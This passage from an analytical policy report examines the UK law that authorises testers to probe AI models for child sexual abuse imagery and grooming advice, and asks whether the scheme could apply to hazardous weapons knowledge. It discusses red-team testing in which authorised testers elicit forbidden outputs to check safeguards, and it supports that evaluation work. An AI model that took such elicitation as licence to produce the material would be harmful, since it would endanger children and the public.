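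The Act does not limit authorisation to a particular kind of organisation. The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) names AI developers and charities such as the IWF as possible testers, and according to the memorandum, officials in the Home Office or another department could also be authorised. A developer could therefore get permission to test its own model. If only developers applied, the public would again depend on companies' reports about themselves.

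Ministers may attach conditions to an authorisation, change or withdraw it, and charge fees to cover their costs. They may also make a breach of the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. The government promised to convene experts in AI and child safety to help design safeguards for sensitive data, prevent leaks and support testers' wellbeing. The ministers' powers are much firmer than the rules that custodians of biology questions have written for themselves, but their value will depend on regulations and conditions that ministers have yet to settle.

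It is still unclear how long testers may keep what they produce. An earlier version of the clause expressly covered "the retention of information". The final text refers more generally to activities "in connection with" testing, and ministers can provide a defence to offences including possession. The regulations could therefore let testers keep images to check a later version of the model, or require them to delete the images immediately.

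The model itself may also become illegal to possess. The Act makes it an offence, with a maximum sentence of five years, to make, possess or supply a program made or adapted to create CSAM. An evaluator might want such a program as a positive control. The offence is not yet in force as of August 2026. It has separate defences for the investigation and prevention of crime, the intelligence services and Ofcom, and ministers can extend the testing defence to it.

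Like the EU's Article 4a on bias audits, the British scheme permits testing but does not require it, so a company that would rather not know what its model can do may choose not to apply. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that some campaigners want the government to go further. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that in February 2026 the minister Kanishka Narayan answered a parliamentary question about making tests compulsory by pointing to existing offences and the measures in the bill.

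### What carries over to hazardous knowledge

The search of LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material is strong evidence that most evaluators don't need to keep dangerous reference data. The law forbids most people from possessing this material, so a few custodians confirm which images are illegal and everyone else gets a tool that recognises them. Specialists could likewise decide which papers are too dangerous for training data and give developers a list of the hashes.

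The custodians would still have reasons to keep the originals. Nobody can calculate a new kind of hash from an old one, so if engineers invent a better hashing method, someone needs the images or papers to rebuild the list. A custodian also needs the original to settle a dispute about a false match.

The comparison fails when the evaluator wants to know what a model can do, because matching hashes only identifies known files. Even in a search of training data, hashes work better for finding pictures than knowledge, because they miss paraphrases.

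| Check | What the evaluator needs | Who must keep dangerous material |
|---|---|---|
| Search training data for known illegal images | A hash list | The bodies that maintain the list |
| Test whether a model can make illegal images | Legal permission and someone to judge the results | Possibly nobody |
| Test whether a model has hazardous knowledge | Questions with answers, or an expert | A custodian or the expert |

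Testing an image generator is in one way easier than testing for knowledge of weapons, because a person can usually recognise an illegal image without comparing it with another. The tester could judge the image, record the result and delete the image, without keeping a collection for the next test. Britain's scheme gives testers the legal permission they would otherwise lack. Such permission would not help an evaluator who can't tell a correct weapon design from a plausible but wrong one.

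The harms also differ. Each extra copy of a photograph of abuse wrongs the person in it, even if nobody uses it, which is a strong reason to forbid possession. A dangerous biology paper harms people if someone acts on it, and the same paper may help a virologist develop a vaccine. A general ban on possession would therefore be much harder to justify for hazardous knowledge. It would also be hard to decide what to ban, since much of that knowledge is ordinary science.

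The British scheme also covers a closer parallel, in which the forbidden material is information. Possessing written guidance on sexually abusing children is already an offence, and the Act lets ministers protect testers from prosecution for that too. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, explains that the scheme can cover tests of whether an AI system gives advice on grooming. An authorised tester may have to obtain the forbidden information from the model to find out whether the safeguards work. A government could use the same arrangement for a narrow class of weapon instructions, with named testers, enforceable conditions and the power to withdraw permission.
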